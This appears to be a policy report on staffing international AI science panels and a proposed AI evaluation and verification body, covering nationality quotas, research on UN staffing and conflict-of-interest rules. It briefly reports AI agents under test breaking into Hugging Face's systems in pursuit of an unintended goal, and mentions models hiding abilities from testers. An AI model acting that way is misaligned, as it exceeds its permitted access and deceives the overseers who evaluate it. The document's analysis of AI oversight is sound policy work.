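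This count is too low because the biographies are only a few lines long. Yoshua Bengio, one of the two co-chairs, is among the best-known researchers on the dangers of advanced AI and runs a nonprofit that tries to design safe systems. Three other members, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf, have advised the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that Bengio also chairs. That makes at least six people with a visible connection to AI safety, or 15% of the panel.

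Six may be enough for a panel whose subjects include schools, farming and jobs as well as dangerous models, but it is a small number if governments want the panel to judge a hard technical question, such as whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers. The panel can consult outside experts informally, but the nationality rules don't apply to the people who supply the answer that way.

### How the panel's first work went down

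The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. The IPCC chose its current authors in 2025 and expects their first volumes in mid-2028. The *Preliminary Report* warns above all that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do.

The members split into seven working groups to write it, according to their own preferences, and anyone could attend any group's meetings. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and other co-chair, told the General Assembly in June that agreement across national lines had been "remarkably easy", according to the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Her claim is plausible, although a co-chair has good reason to praise her panel. Many of the members studied or work at the same few universities, so they may agree easily because they belong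 to one research community, as Corbera and colleagues suspected of the IPCC's authors.

Ressa also admitted that consensus has a drawback. She called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because forty people could sign only what all of them could accept. A large and varied panel therefore tends to produce cautious statements, which are harder to dismiss but can understate a danger that only the specialists recognise.

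The sharpest criticism was about independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the panel had not published its members' individual interests or explained how it settled disagreements. It had named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not disclose the amounts or conditions. They found no evidence of improper influence. They pointed out that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a database, while the IPCC has a committee review them in confidence. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she was not an opponent of the whole idea.

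In September, a British news site more specifically accused the panel of having close links to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*). A limit on nationalities does not address such ties.

Some critics also believed that one school of thought had too much influence. Tucker and colleagues wrote that the emphasis on the most advanced models and on catastrophic risk resembled the research interests of some prominent members. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complained that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design it, and attributed this partly to Bengio's views. Both inferred this influence from the text, without an inside account of the drafting. If they are right, a co-chair with strong views affected the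 report more than the panel's mix of nationalities did. But the evidence could also have persuaded the other members that these risks deserve the space.

The panel's second publication dealt directly with AI safety. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the case. The panel found that the agents had a goal their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let them do so. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring either. Publishing within weeks made the brief useful to the leaders then meeting in New York. However, the panel released it as an unedited advance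 version, and briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as Oweke notes.

Governments' reactions to the panel's work followed their existing positions. The panel presented its report in July at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the EU's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The American representative spoke about adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

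### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Its writers are separate from the people who represent the participating countries. The UK government (2025) says it commissioned Bengio to lead the work and has agreed to supply the secretariat until those countries find a permanent international home for it.

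Under the rules for the first report, the chair appoints the writers and makes the final decision on its scope and wording. Governments each nominate one person to a separate advisory panel, which comments on drafts. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final text can have their views recorded in a footnote or appendix. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets no national quota for the writers, who should come from a range of backgrounds and fields.

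The advisory panel shows whom governments pick when they have a free choice. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* listed 31 nominees in July 2025. Some were respected AI researchers, such as Nuria Oliver for Spain and Yi Zeng for China, but more than half worked for ministries or other public bodies. The United States had nominated a lawyer from its Commerce Department, and Türkiye had nominated the head of European and foreign relations at its industry ministry. Officials like these are sensible choices for a group that tells the chair what governments will find unclear or objectionable, but they would be poorly suited to writing a chapter on biological weapons.

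Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second and latest edition in February 2026. Thirty-three writers worked on it under Bengio, including researchers from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The group has a much higher concentration of safety specialists than the UN panel, but is much less balanced geographically. Only one writer, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, lists an institution outside Europe and North America. The edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work.

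Twenty-nine countries, including China, India, Japan and Kenya, had nominees on the 2026 advisory panel, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States was not among them. It had supported the first edition in January 2025 and commented on drafts of the second, but it declined to back the final text and gave no public reason. The countries that backed the text did not necessarily endorse every finding, because their nominees gave only technical feedback.

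### Which design protects expertise, and which wins acceptance

| | IPCC | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the writers | Bureau that governments elect | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The chair |
| Nationality rule for writers | Balance within each team | At most two per country | None |
| Governments' say over the text | They approve summaries line by line | None | Comments and footnotes |
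| Time to produce a report | About three years after choosing authors | Under five months, for a preliminary report | About a year, including planning |

The Safety Report protects expertise best. If a chapter on cyberattacks lacks a good specialist, the chair can appoint one without asking whether that person's country already has two seats. He can also replace someone who doesn't deliver, while the UN panel has to work with the same forty people until February 2029. But everything depends on one person's judgement and contacts. A chair who knows mainly North American and European researchers will tend to appoint them, and may miss work published in Chinese or Portuguese.

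The UN panel has wider formal acceptance than the Safety Report. Its members received votes from 117 countries, about four times as many as had nominees on the Safety Report's advisory panel. Those countries included Russia, which has no nominee on the advisory panel. But governments voted before the UN panel had written anything, so nobody yet knows whether they will accept findings that hurt their interests.

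The American case suggests that design matters less than politics. The United States backed the first edition of the Safety Report, which came out nine days after President Donald Trump took office and was prepared almost entirely under his predecessor. Trump's administration declined to back the second edition, although it had the same chair and almost the same structure. The administration also voted against the UN panel, whose design is very different. A stronger writing team or better geographical balance probably would not have changed its position.

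The IPCC gets firmer acceptance by letting governments approve its summaries. A minister whose delegation has agreed to every sentence can't easily dismiss the summary. Approval takes a long time, though, and Oweke writes that it has become harder as climate politics has become more divided. An AI report that took three years to write would describe models no longer in use.

Letting governments add footnotes is an easier way to involve them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed pairing a committee of experts with an advisory council that could review the annual report and add footnotes. The Safety Report already had such a rule. A government can use a footnote to object publicly without changing the text, and the footnote implies that the government had no serious objection to the rest. The UN did not adopt the proposal,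 so member states have no formal place to record why they disagree with the UN panel.

The two AI bodies could also divide the work. The Safety Report's specialists could establish the technical facts, and the UN panel could decide what they mean for countries with very different needs. At least four people, including Bengio, have worked for both. The overlap makes cooperation easier, but it also means the two reports are not independent checks on each other, and a mistake in Bengio's judgement could end up in both.

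## What studies find about nationality, performance and trust

Governments mostly argue about nationality on principle, but political scientists have counted who gets the posts, compared the work of differently staffed offices and asked national officials whom they trust. Nearly all of this research is about aid projects, lending and peacekeeping, so it applies to nuclear inspectors or AI testers only where nationality is likely to matter for the same reasons.

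### Who gets the posts

Ordinary professional posts in the UN system have become more evenly spread among nationalities. Parizek and Stephen, in *The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats*, analysed the nationalities of staff at 35 UN bodies from 1997 to 2015. Their panel regression, which follows the same countries and bodies over time, found that the secretariats had grown more representative. The data do not distinguish staff by rank, and they end before most of the rise in China's budget share. Their *Emerging powers want more staff in international organisations* adds that secretariats have long favoured people from developed Western countries, and that rising powers have had mixed success in changing this.

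Senior posts depend more on a country's resources. *Who Runs the International System?* (Novosad and Werker, 2014) examines the top jobs in the UN Secretariat over about sixty years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries held the most posts for their size. Democracy, investment in diplomacy, and economic and military power all predicted how many senior posts a country held, even after controlling for competence and integrity. The researchers could control for those qualities only through national characteristics, because outsiders can't see the candidates the UN rejected. A country that supplied better candidates could therefore appear to have won posts through its power.

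From 1995 to 2022, the five permanent members of the Security Council received over 20% of senior UN appointments, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN*. That is far more than their share of UN membership, which is under 3%, but unremarkable relative to their population or budget contributions. The five have at least a quarter of the world's people, and the United States alone paid 22% or more of the regular budget throughout the period.

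Privilege shows more clearly when a post passes from one national of a country to the next. *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, cites the General Assembly's position that "as a general rule" this should not happen in senior jobs. Yet from 2007 to 2025 every permanent head of the UN's humanitarian office was British, and every head of peacekeeping since 1997 had been French. Such a monopoly narrows the choice of candidates far more than any geographical target does, because it rules out citizens of the other 192 member states.

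Leaders also seem to bring in compatriots at lower levels. At 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, a country's professional staff grew about 4 percentage points faster in the year after one of its nationals served as head or deputy head. Support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally, showed no effect. Leaders' home governments also gave the agencies more voluntary funding, which probably explains part of the growth. However, a government that is already courting an agency may win both the top job and the junior posts that way.

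A country with many experts may still nominate under-qualified people. For *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy*, Arias, Carnegie and Clark (2026) collected data on more than 1,600 senior appointments in the UN system from 1950 to 2022. Populist governments were more likely than others to appoint under-qualified people, but only in powerful states. Arias, Carnegie and Clark argue that weaker states avoid this because they need skilled diplomats to get anything out of the UN. The evidence concerns ambassadors, whom no secretariat selects, so the pattern may not hold for staff.

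Without geographical rules, the UN would probably hire many senior staff from rich countries with active diplomats, rather than hiring purely on merit as critics of the rules tend to assume. Some of these hires would be excellent, but a rule that displaced a well-connected candidate might reduce competence only slightly or not at all.

### Local staff and the results of projects

The effect of nationality on performance is difficult to measure because organisations choose who works where. Richard Clark, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, found that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) take nationality, professional background and gender into account when choosing staff to negotiate with economically powerful countries. If those countries also run their programmes better, the staff assigned to them will look more effective than they are.

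In *Divided loyalties?*, Heinzel (2021) reduced this problem by comparing the same World Bank team leaders on projects in their home countries and abroad. The Bank lends governments money for development projects, and its team leaders check how the governments buy goods and services. The data covered more than 50,000 contracts in 139 countries from 2000 to 2017. If team leaders favoured their compatriots, governments would award more contracts to local companies when the leader came from their country, and would use more "restricted" procedures, such as negotiating with a single supplier.

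Local companies won about 80% of contracts overall, and their chances of winning were 19 to 21 percentage points higher under a leader from their own country. When Heinzel compared only contracts from the same country and year, the difference fell to 6 points, so most of the larger figure probably reflects where and when local leaders served. Restricted procedures were 7 to 8 points less common under local leaders in the simpler comparisons, but only 1 point less common in the strictest one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

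Heinzel concludes that fears of divided loyalty may be overblown and that local leaders use their knowledge to find good local suppliers. This is plausible but a little generous to the local leaders. Judging by its standard error, the strictest result is compatible with anything from about 8 points fewer restricted procedures to 5 or 6 points more. An open tender can also favour a friend if its specifications suit only one firm. The study did not measure the price or quality of what suppliers delivered, and Heinzel could establish the nationality of only 49% of the Bank's team leaders.

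*The Power of Locality* (Eckhard, Korb and colleagues, 2025) measured results more directly, using 5,176 evaluations of projects by five UN bodies that work on development, food, labour and children's welfare. A language model classified the sentences in each evaluation as positive, negative or neutral. The project's score was the percentage of non-neutral sentences that were positive, so an evaluation with 300 positive and 200 negative sentences scores 60%. The average score was 57%.

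They then compared the scores with the share of local people in the offices involved. A 25-percentage-point increase in local staff was associated with a 2.5-point increase in the score. In an earlier comparison with the World Bank's six-step ratings, a rise in the score from 46% to 54% matched one step, so 2.5 points is about a third of a step. The link was stronger for local professionals, whom the UN hires for their knowledge of the country, than for support staff.

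The link probably exists because local staff know the country and people there are more willing to talk to them. UN staff interviewed in Lebanon told Eckhard and colleagues that local staff remembered what had happened five years earlier, before the international staff arrived. But there were only seven interviews, and some were with local staff.

The statistical evidence has weaknesses too. Eckhard and colleagues used only reports in English, and they had no record of which offices ran each project, so they inferred it from how often the report mentioned each town. Their comparison of projects within the same country and organisation removes many differences, but an office may still hire more local people in years when conditions are good and projects are easier.

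Local staff may also be less impartial. Eckhard and colleagues cite a survey of staff from 22 organisations in which respondents named impartiality towards local groups as one of the main things international staff contribute. They also cite a case study of Kosovo, where the biases of local staff affected peacekeeping.

These findings are not evidence for geographical balance in the UN's sense. An office that raises its local staff from 60% to 85% becomes less mixed, and may perform better as a result. For an inspectorate, the equivalent would be sending Iranians to inspect Iran. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars a country's nationals from challenge inspections of that country, because an inspector who knows people at the plant may also be easy to pressure.

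### Mixed peacekeeping forces

Peacekeeping offers a more direct test of mixed nationalities. Bove and Ruggeri (2014), in *Kinds of Blue*, studied UN missions in Africa from 1991 to 2008 and found less violence against civilians where the peacekeepers came from a wider mix of countries. The result held when they accounted for the geographical and linguistic distances between those countries.

One of their two measures, fractionalisation, is the chance that two randomly chosen peacekeepers come from different countries. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared national shares. Two equal contingents give 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, and ten equal contingents give 0.9. A force with 80% of its troops from one country and 2% from each of ten others scores only 0.36, despite having eleven nationalities. The second measure, polarisation, is highest when a force consists of two equal blocs. An organisation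 that reports only how many nationalities it employs therefore omits each nationality's share of staff, which both indices depend on.

More diverse missions may have done better for reasons other than their diversity. The average UN mission in Africa had peacekeepers from 8 countries in the mid-1990s and from 21 in the mid-2000s, according to Ruggeri (2022). Over the same decade, the UN gave its missions stronger mandates to protect civilians and changed how it planned them after its failures in Rwanda and Bosnia. Bove and Ruggeri asked which mix works best for a given number of troops, which accounts for mission size, but mandates, equipment and training are harder to separate from diversity. Governments may also volunteer soldiers more readily for missions they expect to go well.

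Diversity helps in some parts of a peacekeeping mission but not in others. Bove, Ruffa and Ruggeri (2020), in *Composing Peace*, measured linguistic, geographical and religious distance among the troops, between the military commander and the civilian head, between the leaders and the troops, and between the troops and the local population. Their *Improving peacekeeping effectiveness by increasing diversity of mission composition* reports that diversity among the troops and between the two leaders was associated with better results. But missions generally did better when the commander and the troops had similar backgrounds, and troops who resembled the local people met less hostility and had fewer casualties.

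These aims conflict. If a force has two equal contingents that speak different languages, a commander who speaks one of the languages can talk directly to half of the force. With ten such contingents, that falls to 10%. Mixing nationalities therefore makes communication harder, though a common working language can reduce the problem.

Peacekeepers also serve mostly in national units, so a mixed force can consist of battalions that are each from a single country and work in different districts. Its advantage may come from the range of equipment and skills, or because no single government controls the mission. Neither explanation would show that five inspectors of five nationalities work better together than five from the same country.

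Comparisons of whole organisations are even less conclusive. Among 14 UN bodies, donor governments tended to give lower performance ratings to those whose professional staff came from fewer countries. Fourteen bodies are too few to rule out other explanations, and donors may rate a body lower partly because one nationality dominates it.

### Whether balance wins trust

If governments judge a body by who works there, officials from countries with few nationals on its staff should trust it less. In *Birds of a feather?* (2020), Heinzel, Richter and colleagues tested this for the IMF and the World Bank. In 2016 they wrote to 454 senior officials in finance ministries and central banks in a sample of 121 countries, and 169 replied. Most respondents rated both institutions, which gave 290 usable judgements. Respondents judged the institution impartial in about 43% of these.

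The effect of staffing was uncertain. In one of the three main models, the odds of an "impartial" answer fell by 58% with each one-unit rise in under-representation (about 1.4 standard deviations). In the model with the most data, they fell by 22%, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 60% to a rise of about 60%, so the survey results neither rule out nor establish a large effect.

Shared ideas about economics predicted trust more reliably. For each extra point of agreement, on a seven-point scale, between an institution's advice and the country's own policy, the odds that an official called the institution "impartial" were 42% higher. Officials may agree more with institutions they already trust. But officials from countries with freer markets also saw less bias, and the measure of market freedom came from a separate source. Officials with a graduate degree from an American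 economics department had 3.7 times the odds of others of answering "impartial", although this estimate is based on only 99 judgements.

As with IPCC authors, a mix of nationalities may matter less than where people trained. Kharitonova and Bunina (2025) looked at where senior UN officials had studied as well as their nationality.

All these results are correlations. Researchers could get stronger evidence from a survey experiment that showed everyone the same inspection finding, randomly varied the inspectors' nationalities and compared how many people believed it. An experiment in Germany and the United Kingdom in May 2020 used a similar method to test whether endorsements from health ministries, universities, public health agencies and the World Health Organization changed support for COVID-19 measures. On average, the endorsements had little effect. Support rose among people who credited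 the institutions with expertise and fell among those who did not, while perceived bias had no consistent effect. Participants did not learn who worked at the institutions, and governments may react differently from citizens.

Experiments with senior officials are difficult because there are so few of them. If researchers split 169 respondents into two groups, they could reliably detect only differences in trust of about 22 percentage points or more. To detect a 10-point difference, they would need nearly 800 officials, or several from every government in the world.

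### Inspectors and technical evaluators

No published study appears to compare the quality of inspections by the inspectors' nationality. One reason is that when inspectors find nothing, outsiders rarely know whether there was anything to find. Organisations also don't publish who served on each team. Even with those records, a comparison would be misleading, because the governments with the most to hide may also refuse the inspectors they fear most.

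Research on aid and peacekeeping is a poor substitute for research on inspectorates. Badache (2026), in *Promises and challenges of diversity research in the context of international bureaucracies*, argues that researchers should distinguish between international bureaucracies by their tasks, their relationship with clients and the profile of their staff. An aid office and an inspectorate differ in all three. The aid office wants its hosts to succeed and can usually count on their help, but an inspectorate cannot. Aid workers also use general skills such as negotiation far more than a chemist analysing a sample does.

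Inspectors interview operators and read logbooks, so knowing a country's language and industry should help them too, and they need not be citizens to have that knowledge. When Heinzel replaced the team leader's nationality with the number of projects they had supervised in the country, the results were similar though weaker. An inspectorate could therefore get part of the benefit, without the conflict of interest, by keeping foreign inspectors on the same country for longer.

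Estimates of how much national balance lowers the ability of technical staff are still mostly theoretical. The selection model used earlier predicts a loss of about 0.3 standard deviations when a director picks among the best three candidates by nationality. None of the studies above compares people hired for balance with the candidates passed over. An organisation could partly approximate this by comparing the later appraisals of staff from underrepresented states with those of their colleagues. At its recent rate of hiring, the IAEA would need nearly five years of data to detect a loss of 0.3 standard deviations, even if its appraisals measured ability perfectly.

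Nobody knows whether a team of AI testers from several countries would find more faults than an equally skilled team from one country. It might, if testers from different places tried different languages and different kinds of misuse, but nationality would probably matter much less for checking computer records. The effect of nationality would be easier to study in AI testing than in nuclear inspections, because researchers could give many teams the same models with the same hidden faults and count how many each team found.

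## Staffing rules for an international AI evaluation or verification body

Researchers who design AI agreements have worked out how many chips a country might keep in an unmonitored building and how much computing a company might use for training, but they have written far less about who would check compliance. Governments have linked their national AI institutes in a network that tests models jointly, though each country still employs its own testers. Both the research and the network can help in drafting a staffing plan, but neither provides one.

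### What the proposals say about staff

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition that the United States and China would lead. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed, and a technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. The draft has firm rules for a handful of roles:

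- The council appoints the Director-General for four years, may renew the term once and may recall the person.
- American and Chinese inspectors must be physically present before a large training run starts, and either side can withhold approval.
- The two countries supply auditors who work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI developers.
- Every member country sends a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict.
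- When one country accuses another of cheating, both must approve the inspection team.

Nearly all of this concerns which governments send or accept people. The articles on governance, training, chips, research and inspections set no national shares of posts, no test of competence and no limits on ties to AI companies. They also don't clearly distinguish staff from delegates. A representative whom a government sends to decide what counts as forbidden research will probably follow that government's instructions, but the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government.

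Because the council acts by consensus, the rule on the Director-General would protect the head from dismissal by either government alone. But a second term would also need both governments' approval, which would give the head a reason to avoid findings that offend either.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures for checking compliance with a ban on certain AI research. Scher suggests that "a technical body staffed by representatives from certain signatory countries" could carry them out, but treats the body's design as mainly a political question. That is reasonable in a technical paper, though some of the measures depend heavily on who carries them out. One is to interview researchers, possibly with their home country overseeing the interview to prevent misconduct. A researcher who knows of a secret government project is unlikely to mention it in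 front of an official from that government.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) compares verification methods by effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, speed and cost. It has no separate criterion for whether the inspected state would accept the people involved. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) comes closer to a rule on competence. It recommends making technical experts full members of the board overseeing a national project to build human-level AI, but concedes that people agree much less about what counts as expertise in AI than in nuclear safety.

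Staffing rules will matter for some time because equipment can't yet replace human inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often stand in for verification technology that isn't ready. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such inspections are possible now but labour-intensive, and they cannot provide continuous monitoring. Keeping two inspectors at one data centre around the clock, for example, would take 17,520 working hours a year. If each person works 46 weeks of 40 hours, that is almost ten people per site, or about 480 for 50 sites.

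### The network of national institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took this name in December 2025, dropping the word "Safety", and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators.

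Each member of the network sets its own hiring rules. The UK's AI Security Institute accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, while the EU's AI Office takes only EU citizens. A tester may therefore not be a citizen of the country they work for, but the employer still matters. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, wrote that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. This is proper for national officials, but international staff may not advocate for their home governments' interests.

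The network has published three joint tests. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest, in which Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led the work on cyberattacks. Singapore's part gave AI agents tasks, such as finding a fake passport, in English and eight other languages. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and human annotators checked their judgments. Kenya wrote ten of the 158 tasks, and all ten were about fraud. Singapore ran the main tests and led the analysis.

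*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) categorizes what every member did in all three exercises. Every institute that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any exercise, and the United States did not take part in the third. Canada is a rich country, so money alone doesn't explain the pattern. The records don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the network, and Kenya, which checked the Kiswahili answers, had little control over the scoring tools.

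The network has advantages for its members because it needs no treaty or national shares of posts, and each government can vet its own staff. But it hasn't yet faced the kind of dispute in which a tester's nationality would matter most. The third exercise was meant to improve testing methods, and Seah and colleagues identify the models only by letter. If the American institute declared an American company's model safe, China, which isn't a member, would have little reason to believe it.

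### A plan for 300 posts

In this section, the hypothetical 300-post body used earlier both tests models and checks compliance with an agreement. It has 40 leadership and policy staff, 120 model evaluators, 60 on-site inspectors and 80 support staff. All its numbers are illustrative.

The UK institute had about 90 technical people among its 250 staff in August 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to a reply to a member of the European Parliament reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

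| | Leadership and policy (40) | Evaluators (120) | Inspectors (60) | Support (80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of competence | Decide a disputed case and defend the decision | Find 14 of 20 faults hidden in AI models | Mock inspection of a data centre | Ordinary tests for the job |
| Most from one country | 3 | 24 | 3 in each of five specialities | No limit |
| Longest service | 6 years for the top six, 10 for others | 10 years, with a new test after 5 | 10 years | No limit |
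| Access to secrets | Findings and the evidence behind them | Remote use of models; 15 people read dangerous answers | Secrets on site, which stay there | None, except for 5 computer technicians |
| Who may object | Member states, by majority vote, to the top six | No state; a company only over an undeclared conflict of interest | Each state may refuse 4 people per speciality | Nobody |

**Leadership and policy.** The limit of three per country guarantees at least 14 nationalities among the 40. Nationals of the same country would not be allowed to hold the same senior post twice in a row, as they have for decades in some top UN jobs. Members would vote on the Director-General and five deputies one at a time, because a vote on the whole list, like the one on the UN's AI panel, would not let them reject just one person. These six would serve a single term, so they would not need to please governments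 to get another.

Candidates would receive a file of conflicting test results, decide what the body should announce and defend that decision to examiners. A career diplomat could pass, but only after learning how the tests work. The deputy in charge of testing would also take the evaluators' examination.

**Model evaluators.** Candidates would be tested on finding hidden faults. Examiners would mark the papers without knowing names or nationalities, and the body would apply the national limit only to people who had passed. A longer test separates good candidates from weak ones more reliably. Suppose a good candidate has an 80% chance of finding each fault and a weak one has a 50% chance. With 20 faults and a pass mark of 14, the good candidate passes 91% of the time and the weak one 6%. With 10 faults and a pass mark of 7, the pass rates are 88% and 17%.

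The national limit would lower the quality of the staff only slightly. Suppose 1,200 people apply, 47% of them Chinese and 18% American, matching the shares of leading researchers who took their first degrees in those countries. In the selection model used earlier, the best 120 would average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean applicant. With at most 24 from any country, the average would fall to about 1.65. The loss is small because the body is choosing many people from a large pool, but it would grow if few applicants from other countries could pass the test.

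The network's automated judges had trouble with Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so some evaluators should also have to pass a test in a particular language. This rule is better than reserving posts for Indians or Kenyans because it selects for the skill itself. It would still bring in people from countries with few AI companies.

Nationality limits stop one country from dominating but don't help countries with no candidates. The body could therefore use ten of the 120 posts for two-year traineeships open to people from unrepresented states. This would train 50 people in a decade, and they would have to pass the normal examination to stay. The body would pay the trainees itself, because government-sponsored traineeships go mostly to people from rich countries.

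**On-site inspectors.** Suppose the agreement covers 50 data centres, and each gets four five-day visits a year from a team of five. Each team has one specialist each in chips, networks, power and cooling, training software, and computer security. The visits take 5,000 inspector-days a year. If nobody spends more than 100 days a year on site, 50 inspectors can do the work, and ten more would leave some room for short-notice visits.

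This gives the body 12 people in each speciality. A state could refuse any four of them without giving reasons, but only before the body announced an inspection, so at least eight would remain. Since at most three can come from any one country, a government could exclude all of a rival's citizens without leaving the team short of a skill.

The ten-year limit needs a staggered start. If the body hired all 60 staff at once, they would all leave together, much as many of the OPCW's first inspectors did. If the first recruits' limits were instead spread evenly from six to fifteen years, six people would reach their limit each year.

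**Support staff.** Many of these 80 staff would come from the host country, because local people are cheaper to hire and don't need to move. This concentration is risky, as *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) warns that the host of a permanent secretariat may gain influence over it. The body should publish support staff's nationalities and give host-country nationals at most one of the five sensitive technician posts.

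These technicians and the 15 evaluators who read dangerous answers are the 20 people at headquarters who would need the closest vetting. Inspectors would need similar checks, although they could not take files away from a site. Any state could present evidence against one of the 20 to an appeals panel, but it could not veto the appointment.

Under these rules, one country's nationals could hold at most 42 of the 220 non-support posts, or 19%. The United States would get 32 to 43 of the body's 300 posts under the UN formula, so this limit is close to what large contributors already expect.

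### Ties to AI companies

A strict nationality rule does not prevent financial conflicts of interest, such as an evaluator owning shares that would gain value from a favourable report. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern and that have no other significant business with those companies. It also asks that evaluators' pay not depend on their findings and that their funding continue even if they embarrass a company. A government-funded body could meet most of these conditions from the start, but it would still need conflict-of-interest rules for individual employees.

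All staff except support staff would declare their employers for the past five years, shares and share options, close relationships with company staff, and any talks about a new job. The body would publish the past employers and keep the rest confidential, since few people would want their family's finances published. An evaluator who began job talks with a company would stop working on its models the same day.

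Evaluators would have to sell their shares in AI companies. Shares in private companies can be hard to sell, so evaluators who hadn't yet sold theirs could write tests but not help judge any company's results. Keeping them away from only that company's models wouldn't be enough, because a harsh report on a competitor could also raise the value of their shares.

No more than 12 of the 120 evaluators could have worked for the same company in the previous three years, and nobody could test a former employer's models for two years after leaving it. The body would then lose at most a tenth of its evaluators for any one test, but they would be the people who know that company's systems best. They could still answer colleagues' questions in writing, so that there would be a record of their advice.

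This would be much stricter than what national institutes have done. The British and American institutes set performance targets for hiring people with experience at leading AI companies, according to CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. In less than three months, the British institute had recruited people whose combined experience at such companies exceeded 50 years. That was a sensible way to build a team quickly. An international body could recruit from the same companies but would have to spread its hiring among them, partly because most of the largest are American.

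Evaluators' departures are harder to regulate than their hiring. An evaluator could judge a company leniently in the hope of getting a job there. A cooling-off period would bar evaluators from joining any company whose models they had tested in the past two years. It would last 12 months for those who had worked inside companies or read dangerous answers from models, and six months for the rest.

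The body should pay departing evaluators while they are barred from taking company jobs. If 18 evaluators left each year and half of them wanted such jobs, paying those nine for a full year would cost 7.5% of the evaluators' pay bill. A ban alone might not hold up in court, because California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from taking a job. The body could pay monthly and stop if someone broke the rule, and companies could promise not to hire evaluators early.

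The cooling-off period would probably deter some good applicants, especially those with the best alternatives. If the body had to drop one of these rules to fill its posts, it could reasonably choose the six-month period for ordinary evaluators, because the bans on holding shares and on testing a former employer protect the findings more directly.

About 18 of the 120 evaluators would work inside companies at any time, enough for the repeated assessments estimated earlier. Each would move to a different company every year and always work with at least one colleague who had a different nationality and a different previous employer. A year is long enough to learn how a company works, though some evaluators would surely make friends there.

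### The rules in three settings

In a body open to every UN member, the rule most likely to fail is the pass mark for evaluators. Most of the 193 members would have few citizens who could pass at first, yet all of them would have a say in the budget. Informal pressure can affect hiring even among 27 countries. Transformer reported that pressure to balance nationalities had slowed hiring at the EU's AI Office and shrunk its pool of candidates, although a consultant on EU staffing doubted that any formal rule required such a balance. Low pay and slow procedures also hurt recruitment, so it's unclear how much of the delay was due to nationality.

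The first signs of failure would be exceptions, such as waivers for particular candidates or posts left empty until someone from the right country passed. Then the pass rate would rise while the staff's work got worse. The body could detect this by giving its evaluators 20 hidden faults to find each year and publishing the share they found. If that share fell from 80% to 65% as the pass rate doubled, the examination would no longer be screening out weak evaluators. The examiners would have to keep some faults secret and reuse them each year, because otherwise a fall could mean only that the new faults were harder to find.

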